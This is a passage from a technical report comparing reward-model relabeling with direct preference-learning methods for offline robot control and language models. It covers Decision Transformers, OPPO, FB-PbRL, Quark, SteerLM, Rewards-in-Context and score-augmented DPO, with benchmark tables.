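The comparison between OPPO and the relabeled Decision Transformer is cleaner because they use similar sequence models and the same research group ran both. With scripted labels, OPPO's total of 717.7 beats the relabeled policy's 683.0 and slightly exceeds the 714.5 of a Decision Transformer with true rewards. OPPO's whole lead over the relabeled policy comes from the three hopper datasets, where it is ahead by 41.8 points in total. It is behind by 7.1 points in total on the other six. On two of the hopper datasets, the relabeled policy's scores had standard deviations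 above 20 across three runs.

OPPO's hopper scores also match those that Kang and colleagues report for 50,000 comparisons, far more than anyone would collect from people. The hopper total falls from 283 to 254 with 1,000 comparisons and to 251 with 500. Replacing only the hopper scores with those for 1,000 comparisons would shrink OPPO's lead over the relabeled policy from 34.7 points to less than 6.

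The relabeled Decision Transformer may have performed worse because its target returns came from experiments with true rewards. Still, having to find better targets is a disadvantage of relabeling that OPPO avoids.

OPPO's results with human labels are more impressive. Kang and colleagues trained it on comparisons collected by Kim and colleagues, only a few hundred per dataset. OPPO averaged 95.6 on four locomotion datasets, against 83.7 for IQL with Preference Transformer rewards and 84.4 for IQL with true rewards. On the Robosuite arm, the corresponding figures were 88.8, 74.7 and 78.6.

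Most of the locomotion gain comes from hopper-medium-expert, where IQL is erratic even with the true reward. The Robosuite gain is more convincing. With recordings from six operators of varying skill, OPPO succeeded 86.7% of the time at moving the can, against 50.5% for IQL with Preference Transformer. With recordings from one skilled operator, it led by only 5.6 points. The lead may be larger with mixed operators because the vector separates their styles, so conditioning on $z^*$ selects the better ones. A Decision Transformer with a good learned reward might do the same. Testing one on the same human labels would show how much of the gain comes from skipping the reward and how much from replacing IQL with a sequence model.

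### Results where the labels matter more

Locomotion scores can be high with almost any reward. Kang and Oh chose robot-arm datasets where scores are sensitive to the reward, which makes them a harder test. The table shows success rates averaged over eight tasks with scripted labels. IQL with the true reward reaches an average of 86.1%.

| Method | 500 comparisons | 1,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
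| Markovian reward model, then IQL | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Preference Transformer, then IQL | 40.9 | 38.7 |
| IPL | 23.8 | 29.9 |
| DPPO | 15.2 | 15.8 |

In these experiments, none of which used return-conditioned policies, relabeling does much better than training the policy directly on preferences. There are exceptions, such as pressing a button from above, where IPL succeeded 34.7% of the time with 500 comparisons, against 10.1% for the Markovian reward model. Doubling the number of labels barely helps DPPO, so a shortage of comparisons isn't its main problem. Kang and Oh took the results for every method except the Markovian reward model from earlier experiments by Choi and colleagues, so differences in code may account for some of the gap. The comparison may also favor reward models because the scripted teacher judges clips by summed reward, the same assumption reward models are built on.

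Yang, Hsu and colleagues tested both kinds of method on low-quality recordings of simulated robots, with 2,000 scripted comparisons per task. Returns can reach about 1,000. The first two methods in the table train the policy directly on preferences. OPRL and LiRE fit reward models. Yang and Hsu's team developed FB-PbRL.

| Robot | DPPO | OPPO | OPRL | LiRE | FB-PbRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 202 | 251 | 276 | 313 | 622 |
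| Walker | 242 | 248 | 254 | 233 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 309 | 569 | 631 | 379 | 847 |
| Point mass | 16 | 24 | 338 | 102 | 571 |

(The published cheetah average for OPPO is 200.9, but its four task scores average 250.7, which the table uses.)

OPRL beats both direct methods on every robot, but unlike them, it could choose which pairs to have labeled. LiRE could not choose its pairs either, and it does better than OPPO on the cheetah and the point mass but worse on the walker and the quadruped. The point mass has to reach a particular corner, and OPPO almost never got it there. OPPO is the only method in the table designed like a return-conditioned policy, and this weakness is consistent with such policies' dependence on complete good episodes.

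### Learning the dynamics before the preferences

FB-PbRL's scores are the best argument that a policy can do without a reward model. The method gets the missing information about dynamics from the unlabeled recordings, before it uses any comparison:

1. A backward network turns each state into a vector $B(s)$.
2. A forward network learns to predict which states an agent will visit later, given its current state, its action and a task vector $z$.
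3. For any $z$, the policy takes the action whose predicted future states line up best with $z$.
4. The comparisons are used to search for one vector $z$ that points toward the average $B(s)$ of preferred clips and away from that of rejected clips.
5. Further training adjusts the networks and $z$ together.

With the networks frozen, the fourth step fits only a few hundred parameters and the problem is convex, so the optimizer can't get stuck in a poor local optimum. It could when training a reward network with 70,000 parameters.

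The clearest controlled evidence for dropping the reward model comes from Yang, Hsu and colleagues. To isolate its effect, they kept the same pretraining but added back a separate Bradley-Terry reward model to specify the task. Average returns fell from 621.7 to 536.6 on the cheetah, from 794.5 to 600.6 on the walker and from 846.9 to 714.1 on the quadruped. They also plotted learned against true rewards in two walker tasks, and the learned rewards clustered toward the middle of the range.

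It is weaker evidence against relabeling. The derivation assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the features in $B(s)$, with weights that can be calculated from $z$. Every $z$ therefore implies a reward for every state, which a program could store. The improvement may come from fitting the preferences with good features learned from unlabeled data. A relabeling method could also use those features, by fitting a small linear reward model on top of them and training a Decision Transformer on the relabeled trajectories, but nobody appears to have tried this.

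FB-PbRL needs recordings that cover the task. When the point mass had to reach the bottom right corner, which the recordings rarely include, the method earned a return of 6.2, compared with 53.2 for OPRL. Its policy depends on estimates of future value, so its results are weak evidence of how a return-conditioned policy would do.

### Preferences as part of the input

In-context reinforcement learning trains one transformer on many tasks. The transformer then adapts to a new task from a few recordings given as input, with no change to its weights. Most such methods need rewards in the recordings. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026) replaces those rewards with preferences, using a direct method for one kind of label and a reward model for the other.

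When labels compare two actions in one state, where $Z(s)$ cancels, the paper trains the policy with a DPO-style loss. When labels compare whole trajectories, it describes direct optimization as less straightforward and returns to relabeling. A transformer takes a labeled pair as context and assigns a reward to every step. The relabeled trajectories then go to an existing in-context method.

On a simulated arm that reaches for a target, training directly on preferences did better than a transformer pretrained with true rewards and the correct actions. In a dark room with a hidden goal, the reward-trained transformer did better, though the gap closed when the context recordings were good. With trajectory labels, the version with learned rewards did better than one that received the preferences but no rewards. A script generated the action labels from each action's true advantage, which human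 labelers rarely know.

Anyone implementing their direct loss should rederive it. The published formula divides one logarithm by another, where DPO takes the logarithm of a ratio. The KL term also has its two policies in the reverse of the order that gives the exponential solution. Their final version avoids the first problem by using a uniform reference policy, whose terms cancel.

### Labels, recordings and computing time

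CPL's preference loss uses only labeled clips, while relabeling uses the rewards learned from those clips to label every recording. When Tu and colleagues kept the learned rewards but left out the recordings without preference labels, DTR's average score fell by 11.4%, though the drop was only 1% to 2% on the three HalfCheetah datasets.

That average probably understates the loss for a small project. The preference dataset had 2,000 pairs of 200-step clips, or up to 800,000 steps. A project with 100 pairs of 100-step clips would have at most 20,000 steps, and a policy trained on those alone would have almost nothing to imitate.

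Direct methods can also use unlabeled data. OPPO and FB-PbRL both train on all of it, and DPPO labels more of it automatically. A CPL policy can first learn to imitate the behavior in the whole dataset and then learn from the comparisons, though the comparisons would still give it no specific information about most of the states there.

Reward models have an advantage when a laboratory has several tasks. A preference for smooth motion can carry over to a different robot, while a policy's motor commands usually can't. *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model and a shared representation of preferences on old tasks, then transfers both to a new one without collecting new labels. The paper reports results that match or exceed those of agents trained with real human labels. However, the agent has to practice on the new task, so the method doesn't work on a fixed dataset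 alone.

*Contrastive Preference Learning* presents reduced computation as a main benefit, because it uses supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning. This is a good argument against relabeling followed by IQL or DTR. It is a weak argument against relabeling for a plain Decision Transformer, which also uses only supervised learning. In Tu and colleagues' setup, fitting the reward model takes about two minutes of a run that lasts hours. OPPO may well need more computation than relabeling, since it trains an encoder for whole trajectories as well as a policy. FB-PbRL overtook the strongest earlier method on the walker tasks after about an hour of fine-tuning, but that hour excludes its pretraining, which is worthwhile only if several tasks share it.

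### How direct methods fail

A direct loss depends on the gap between two clips, so training can lower the loss without improving the policy. Suppose the log-probability is −1 for the preferred action and −3 for the rejected one, a gap of 2. If these fall to −5 and −9, the gap grows to 4 and the loss improves, even though the preferred action has become less likely. Dong and colleagues counter this by giving the rejected action less weight. With a weight of 0.5, the same change shrinks the gap from 0.5 to −0.5, so the loss gets worse. DPPO's distance has a similar weakness, because the policy can always move farther from a rejected clip. That might explain scores below those of plain cloning.

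Direct losses can also penalize actions for a bad starting state. In a random pair of clips, one ant may start beside the goal and the other on its back. People pick the first, so the loss discourages whatever the second ant did, including a sensible attempt to get up. A reward model can assign a low reward to the state of lying upside down, but CPL and DPPO can change only the choice of action in that state. Pairing clips that start from the same situation, as Nayak and colleagues did, removes most of this problem.

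Tu and colleagues argue that direct methods generalize poorly to unfamiliar situations and so struggle to outperform their dataset. The study they cite for this compared methods for language models. A plain Decision Transformer has much the same limitation.

Training the policy directly on preferences makes errors harder to catch before the policy runs. With a learned reward, someone can watch the ten highest-ranked episodes and fix the labels before policy training begins. For CPL, the closest check is whether the policy gives preferred held-out clips a higher total log-probability, but this is weak evidence of which states the policy will reach when it acts. OPPO allows a better check because people can watch the recorded episodes nearest to $z^*$.

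For someone who already plans to train a Decision Transformer, OPPO is the direct method most worth trying alongside it. It uses the same recordings and comparisons, but doesn't require choosing a zero point or a target return. CPL makes more sense when most recordings have labels and the paired clips start from similar states. Neither method solves the stitching problem when good behavior is scattered across many episodes. In that case, a reward model lets the user switch to a temporal-difference method without collecting new labels.

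## Applying the procedure to language models

The relabeling procedure also works on text. A trajectory is one response from a language model, an action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the state is the prompt plus the response so far. Labelers compare two responses to the same prompt, and the other steps stay the same.

Some of the problems that return-conditioned policies have in robotics are smaller or absent in text generation. The state contains all the earlier text, so the policy receives any history the reward depends on. Adding a given token to a state always produces the same next state, so chance events can't make a bad choice look good, although the user's replies reintroduce chance in longer conversations. Stitching also matters less because once two responses differ, they never reach the same state again, so parts of them can't be joined. Sodhi and colleagues,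 in *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation*, therefore expect a Decision Transformer to do about as well as a temporal-difference method on dialogue. The Decision Transformer still needs examples of complete good responses.

### One score for the whole response

A reward model for text usually outputs its score only at the end of the response. If a five-token response scores 0.8, its rewards are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0.8, and its return-to-go is 0.8 at every token. The program can therefore put the score in the prompt once and doesn't need to subtract rewards from it while the model writes.

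The drawback is that a false sentence in an otherwise good answer gets the same high score as the sentences around it. Only the frequency of such sentences across many answers can correct this, as with stumbles in robot clips.

With language models, the zero point of the reward causes a different problem than with robots, because it can vary between prompts. Labelers compare responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt changes no predicted preference. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *HelpSteer2* that a response with a score of 4 may therefore be no better than a response to another prompt with a score of 2. If a policy trains on such scores, requesting a 4 partly tells it to write as it would for prompts that happen to get high scores. Ranking responses within each prompt avoids this, and so does training the reward model on ratings that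 use one scale for all prompts.

### Scoring tokens or steps

Suppose an answer has three sentences, and the second is false. The sentences get rewards of 2, −1 and 2, so the returns-to-go are 3, 1 and 2. A policy trained on these returns learns to write the false sentence when conditioned on a return of 1. If the whole answer instead gets a single score of 3, the policy learns to write that sentence when conditioned on a return of 3.

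The target return has to change as the model generates text, so the program must either run the reward model after each sentence or update the target on a fixed schedule, as with robots.

Token-level rewards also make length matter. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward doesn't affect comparisons between robot clips of equal length, but responses differ in length, so comparing them helps determine $c$. But any preference for long answers raises $c$. If $c$ is 0.01, a 300-token answer gets 2 points more than a 100-token one just for being longer.

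### A Decision Transformer for dialogue

Sodhi and colleagues first trained distilGPT2, a small, 82-million-parameter model, to reproduce human replies in service conversations. They then generated new replies with the model and used BERTScore, an automatic similarity measure, to compare each one with the person's actual reply. Replies scoring above 0.6 got a return of 1 and the rest got 0, so the labels came from neither comparisons nor ratings.

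The Decision Transformer was trained on all the replies, with each reply's return included in the input. When it generated new replies, the return in the input was set to 1. The table shows the percentage of new replies that passed the similarity test.

| Training data | Customer service | Hotels, trains and restaurants | Movie tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human replies only | 27.6 | 13.0 | 44.6 |
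| All collected replies, without labels | 28.5 | 16.3 | 45.0 |
| Only the best replies | 30.7 | 17.9 | 45.3 |
| All replies with their returns (Decision Transformer) | 32.1 | 17.1 | 46.0 |

Conditioning on the return does about as well as imitating the best examples, as in Chen and colleagues' robot experiments. With a quarter as much data, the Decision Transformer led by about 2 points on the first two datasets. People rated 100 replies from 1 to 3 for similarity to the human reply. The Decision Transformer averaged 2.36, compared with 2.27 for imitating the best examples and 1.98 for the original model.

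The temporal-difference method, ILQL, worked better at ranking the original model's replies than at writing its own. When ILQL and the Decision Transformer ranked the same replies, ILQL picked a passing one more often in customer service (28.5% to 25.7%), and the Decision Transformer did so slightly more often on movie tickets. These results loosely fit the prediction that neither method has a large advantage on text.

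### Quark's reward tokens

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, replace the numerical return with a label for its rank. Quark repeats three steps:

1. The language model writes responses, and a reward function scores them.
2. A program sorts all the responses by score and divides them into five equal groups. Each group has its own special token.
3. The model trains to reproduce each response after its group's token, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

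After the first round, the model writes new responses with the top group's token in its input. The user includes the same token in the input when running the finished model. Quark isn't an offline method because each round adds new text, but its training step is the same as for relabeled data.

The original rewards came from automatic classifiers for toxicity and sentiment. GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries for 52% of prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. PPO, the standard online reinforcement learning method for language models, reduced this to 4.4%, and Quark to 3.5%. When people compared the two methods' outputs on such prompts, they judged each less toxic 12% of the time and the rest ties, so the small difference in the automatic score may not mean much.

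In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024), Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues used Quark to train the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J to summarize Reddit posts. Their reward model was trained on human comparisons, so their method is much closer to the procedure in this report's earlier chapters on robots. They found it crucial to form the five groups separately for each prompt. They don't explain why, but the arbitrary offset in reward between prompts is a plausible reason.

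Quark scored higher than an existing PPO model on the reward model, 3.52 against 3.38, but its summaries won only 36% of comparisons with PPO's when GPT-4 was the judge. When Abadal Lloret and colleagues replaced the special tokens with the words "Excellent", "Good", "Mediocre", "Bad" and "Horrible", the score rose to 3.58 and the win rate to 50%. A language model has already learned these words in pretraining, but it has to learn new tokens from scratch.

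Both versions used about 19,000 prompts, compared with 116,000 for PPO. But they generated 96 summaries per prompt in each of ten rounds, almost 2 million in total, so using fewer prompts did not save computing time.

### SteerLM's attribute values

SteerLM, which Yi Dong and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses ratings instead of comparisons. As *HelpSteer* (2023) describes it, a prediction model learns from human ratings, then labels a larger set of responses with attribute values. A language model then learns to write each response given its prompt and those values.

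For *HelpSteer2*, about 1,000 people rated 21,362 responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, each from 0 to 4. At least three people rated each response. Wang, Dong and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter reward model on these ratings and used it to label 100,000 other conversations. At run time, they requested scores of 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 2 for complexity and verbosity.

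Ordinary SteerLM includes no check that the model's responses have the requested values. SteerLM 2.0 trains the model toward the ideal conditional policy, using the same Bayes' rule reweighting that Wachi and colleagues apply to recorded actions. Under this policy, the probability of a response is proportional to the probability that an unconditioned model writes it, multiplied by the probability that it has the requested values. The model being trained writes ten responses to each of 20,000 prompts and learns to favor those for which this product is high relative to its own probability of writing them.

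### Several rewards in one prompt

*Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses existing reward models, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. The standard kind of reward model it describes learns from comparisons. The method rescales each model's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, rounds them to one decimal place, and writes them into the prompt as text. The language model trains first on all the responses, good and bad, and then on a filtered mixture of old responses and new ones it generated when the prompt asked for high scores.

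Users say how much they care about each quality, and a formula turns these weights into requested scores. With $N$ rewards, any reward with a weight of at least $1/N$ gets the highest score in the training data, $r^{\max}$. One with a smaller weight $w$ gets

$$R = N w\,(r^{\max} - r^{\min}) + r^{\min}$$

Suppose both rewards range from −2 to 3, and the user gives helpfulness a weight of 0.8 and harmlessness 0.2. The requested rewards are then 3 for helpfulness and 2 × 0.2 × 5 − 2 = 0 for harmlessness. One model can therefore serve many users. Yang, Pan and colleagues report using about 10% of the computing time of a reinforcement learning method that trains a separate model for each set of weights.

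| Method | What the program labels | Label in the input | Request at run time | Source of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue Decision Transformer | Replies from the starting model | 0 or 1 | 1 | Similarity to a human reply |
| Quark | Fresh responses in every round | One of five rank tokens | The top token | Classifiers, or comparisons in later work |
| SteerLM | An existing set of conversations | Five values from 0 to 4 | High quality, moderate length | Ratings |
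| Rewards-in-Context | Existing responses, then new ones | One number per reward | Scores based on user weights | Existing reward models |

### Reward conditioning against DPO

DPO trains on fixed pairs of responses and, according to *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), takes less computing and engineering than PPO, which needs new responses throughout training. A simpler alternative is to imitate only the preferred responses. On Reddit summarization, *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) found that this barely improved on the starting model, while DPO beat even the best of several sampled summaries. So to compete with DPO on this kind of task, reward conditioning has to do more than imitate the preferred responses.

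*HelpSteer2* has the most useful comparison. All the methods start from the same Llama 3 70B base model and use the same human ratings, though their other training data differs. MT-Bench tests whether a model can follow instructions with several requirements, and TruthfulQA tests whether it chooses true answers over false ones. AlpacaEval consists mostly of simple requests, and Arena Hard consists mostly of difficult coding problems.

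| Method | MT-Bench (out of 10) | TruthfulQA (%) | AlpacaEval (%) | Arena Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 7.96 | 60.3 | 32.9 | 39.6 |
| DPO | 8.04 | 63.2 | 30.7 | 41.8 |
| DPO with added rounds | 8.09 | 63.3 | 29.2 | 42.5 |
| PPO | 8.13 | 56.3 | 33.2 | 39.9 |
| SteerLM | 8.17 | 59.2 | 31.1 | 39.3 |
| SteerLM 2.0, two rounds | 8.28 | 59.1 | 29.9 | 39.1 |

SteerLM comes first on MT-Bench but does slightly worse than plain supervised training on the other three tests. The researchers also used MT-Bench to choose which version of each model to keep, so it is the least independent of the four tests. DPO is better at distinguishing true from false answers, but its lead on Arena Hard is only about as large as the margin of error.

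Labels helped much more when the training responses varied in quality. On a crowd-written dataset, adding SteerLM's labels raised MT-Bench from 6.75 to 7.44 and Arena Hard from 9.8 to 19.2. On the main dataset, which came mostly from a strong language model, adding the labels raised MT-Bench by only 0.21 and didn't improve Arena Hard. Similarly, in the robot experiments, rewards added little when nearly all the recorded behavior was good.

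Abadal Lloret and colleagues also compared conditioning with DPO for a 2.8-billion-parameter chatbot. GPT-3.5 labeled each response with one of four phrases, from "Harmful" to "Harmless and very helpful". After 20 rounds, the model gave fewer harmful responses than an existing DPO model and was nearly as helpful. A SteerLM-style version, which wrote the same categories as numbers, was no more helpful than the starting model and reduced harm partly by declining to answer. The comparison favors the phrase-conditioned model because GPT-3.5 apparently also graded the final responses, and someone else had trained the DPO model.

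### Putting scores into DPO's prompts

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) combine the two approaches in *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs*. They use UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 10. From two responses rated 9 and 8, they make two training pairs. The first response is preferred when the prompt requests a score of 9, and the second is preferred when it requests 8. They then train the model on both pairs with ordinary DPO. After training, users request a score of 10.

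The table shows AlpacaEval win rates, corrected for length, and Arena Hard scores.

| Training | Qwen2-7B: AlpacaEval | Qwen2-7B: Arena Hard | Gemma-2-9B: AlpacaEval | Gemma-2-9B: Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 20.9 | 24.3 | 49.2 | 42.8 |
| DPO | 21.5 | 21.9 | 50.7 | 35.8 |
| DPO with scores in the prompts | 31.2 | 30.1 | 59.3 | 43.9 |
| The same, from half the original pairs | 29.6 | 26.9 | 53.1 | 41.3 |

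The third method trains on twice as many pairs as plain DPO, but the version in the last row trains on the same number and still does better. The wording of the prompt accounts for some of the improvement. When the plain DPO version of Qwen received the same request for a 10, its AlpacaEval win rate rose from 21.5 to 24.4, which is about 3 of the 10 points the method gained. On six academic tests, the method's average was within one point of plain DPO's for every model.

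The version closest to relabeling with learned rewards uses only GPT-4's choice in each pair, not its ratings. Zhang and colleagues first trained Qwen with plain DPO, then scored each response by how much more likely DPO had made it, the reward implied by the DPO derivation. They then trained the original Qwen again with these scores in the prompts. It reached an AlpacaEval win rate of 32.6 and an Arena Hard score of 28.3, about as good as with the ratings. The reward learned from comparisons therefore contained information that a single run of DPO hadn't used.

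Their method also had a higher AlpacaEval win rate than SteerLM when both started from the same model and were trained on UltraFeedback. This suggests that contrasting two responses helps beyond imitating each under its own label. It also means that the combined method's results aren't evidence about a plain return-conditioned policy, which is trained only by imitation.

### Requests outside the training data

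When a model has scores in its prompt, the quality of its output changes with the score requested, at least within the usual range. The Qwen model of Zhang and colleagues had win rates of 31.2, 28.7 and 25.6 for requests of 10, 8 and 6. A score of 10 is rare in the data, so the best result depends partly on extrapolation, but 10 is still on the scale that GPT-4 used, while a request for 15 would be outside it. Yang, Pan and colleagues suggest that conditioned models may be able to extrapolate to higher rewards than they trained on, but their formula never sets the request above the training maximum. Rank tokens and verbal labels avoid out-of-range requests because there is no token or label above the top one.

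A request for several attributes can also fall outside the data even when each value is common on its own. In *HelpSteer2*, helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94, so almost no examples combine helpfulness 4 with correctness 0. High helpfulness and high harmlessness can also be a rare combination, because the two often conflict. The second training stage of *Rewards-in-Context* adds new responses to fill this gap.

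The same value can also mean different things in different datasets. The original HelpSteer work requested a value of 4 for complexity and verbosity. Responses in *HelpSteer2* are about three times as long, and Wang, Dong and colleagues got better answers by requesting 2.

### Reward models that favor length

People often prefer longer answers because longer answers tend to contain more useful information, and a reward model trained on comparisons can learn to reward length itself. A policy conditioned on a high score would then write more than necessary. In the Reddit experiment, PPO's summaries were more than twice as long as the starting model's, while Quark's were 58% longer. However, Abadal Lloret and colleagues excluded summaries longer than 64 tokens from Quark's training, so the difference isn't clear evidence that conditioning resists the bias.

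An AI judge can have the same bias, which makes win rates harder to interpret. That bias doesn't explain Quark's poor result against PPO, though, because the version with verbal labels wrote even shorter summaries and tied with PPO.

SteerLM's separate verbosity rating lets the user request a helpful answer of moderate length. Its MT-Bench answers averaged 1,444 characters, slightly fewer than the 1,514 from supervised training alone. Someone with only preference comparisons could try writing both the learned score and the response's length into the prompt. The policy could then learn what high-scoring responses look like at each length, though the score would still be biased.

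### Good answers that DPO makes less likely

DPO treats a pair of responses rated 9 and 8 much like a pair rated 9 and 1. If the first pair is the only training data, the policy that minimizes the loss never generates the response rated 8, even though that response is nearly as good as the one rated 9.

Zhang and colleagues measured this on held-out prompts, using rejected responses rated 5 or higher. DPO made these responses substantially less likely. When the prompts included scores, training made them only slightly less likely, because each one is the preferred response when the prompt requests its own score.

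The preferred response can become less likely too, as long as the gap between the two still grows. Richard Pang and colleagues (2024) counter this by adding an ordinary imitation loss on the preferred response. *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes a similar addition to DPO. It also describes reward-aware preference optimization, which trains the policy to match its gap between the two responses to the gap between their reward scores, instead of widening it without limit. For responses rated 9 and 8, the target gap would be small, so the second response would lose little probability.

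Reward conditioning by imitation doesn't have this failure, because training never directly lowers a response's probability. The method relies on the reward label to distinguish good responses from bad ones, so a model that ignores the label imitates both.

### Use in large models

NVIDIA has used reward conditioning beyond small experiments. Wang, Dong and colleagues list SteerLM, along with DPO and reinforcement learning, among the methods used to tune the in-house models that wrote many of the responses in *HelpSteer2*. They also conditioned some models on random attribute values to vary the responses. For the preference stage of Nemotron-4 340B, NVIDIA used DPO and reward-aware optimization. Yu and colleagues describe OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as products of large-scale reinforcement learning. These examples are too few to show how common reward conditioning is among today's largest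 models.

Researchers still use SteerLM as a baseline. *Steerable by Design* (2026), which builds conditioning into a model's initial training, includes a SteerLM-style baseline trained on 361,018 conversations with a list of attributes and levels in each prompt. These labels name the concept that shaped a reply, so the aim is to control the topic or style of the model's writing rather than to request a higher score.
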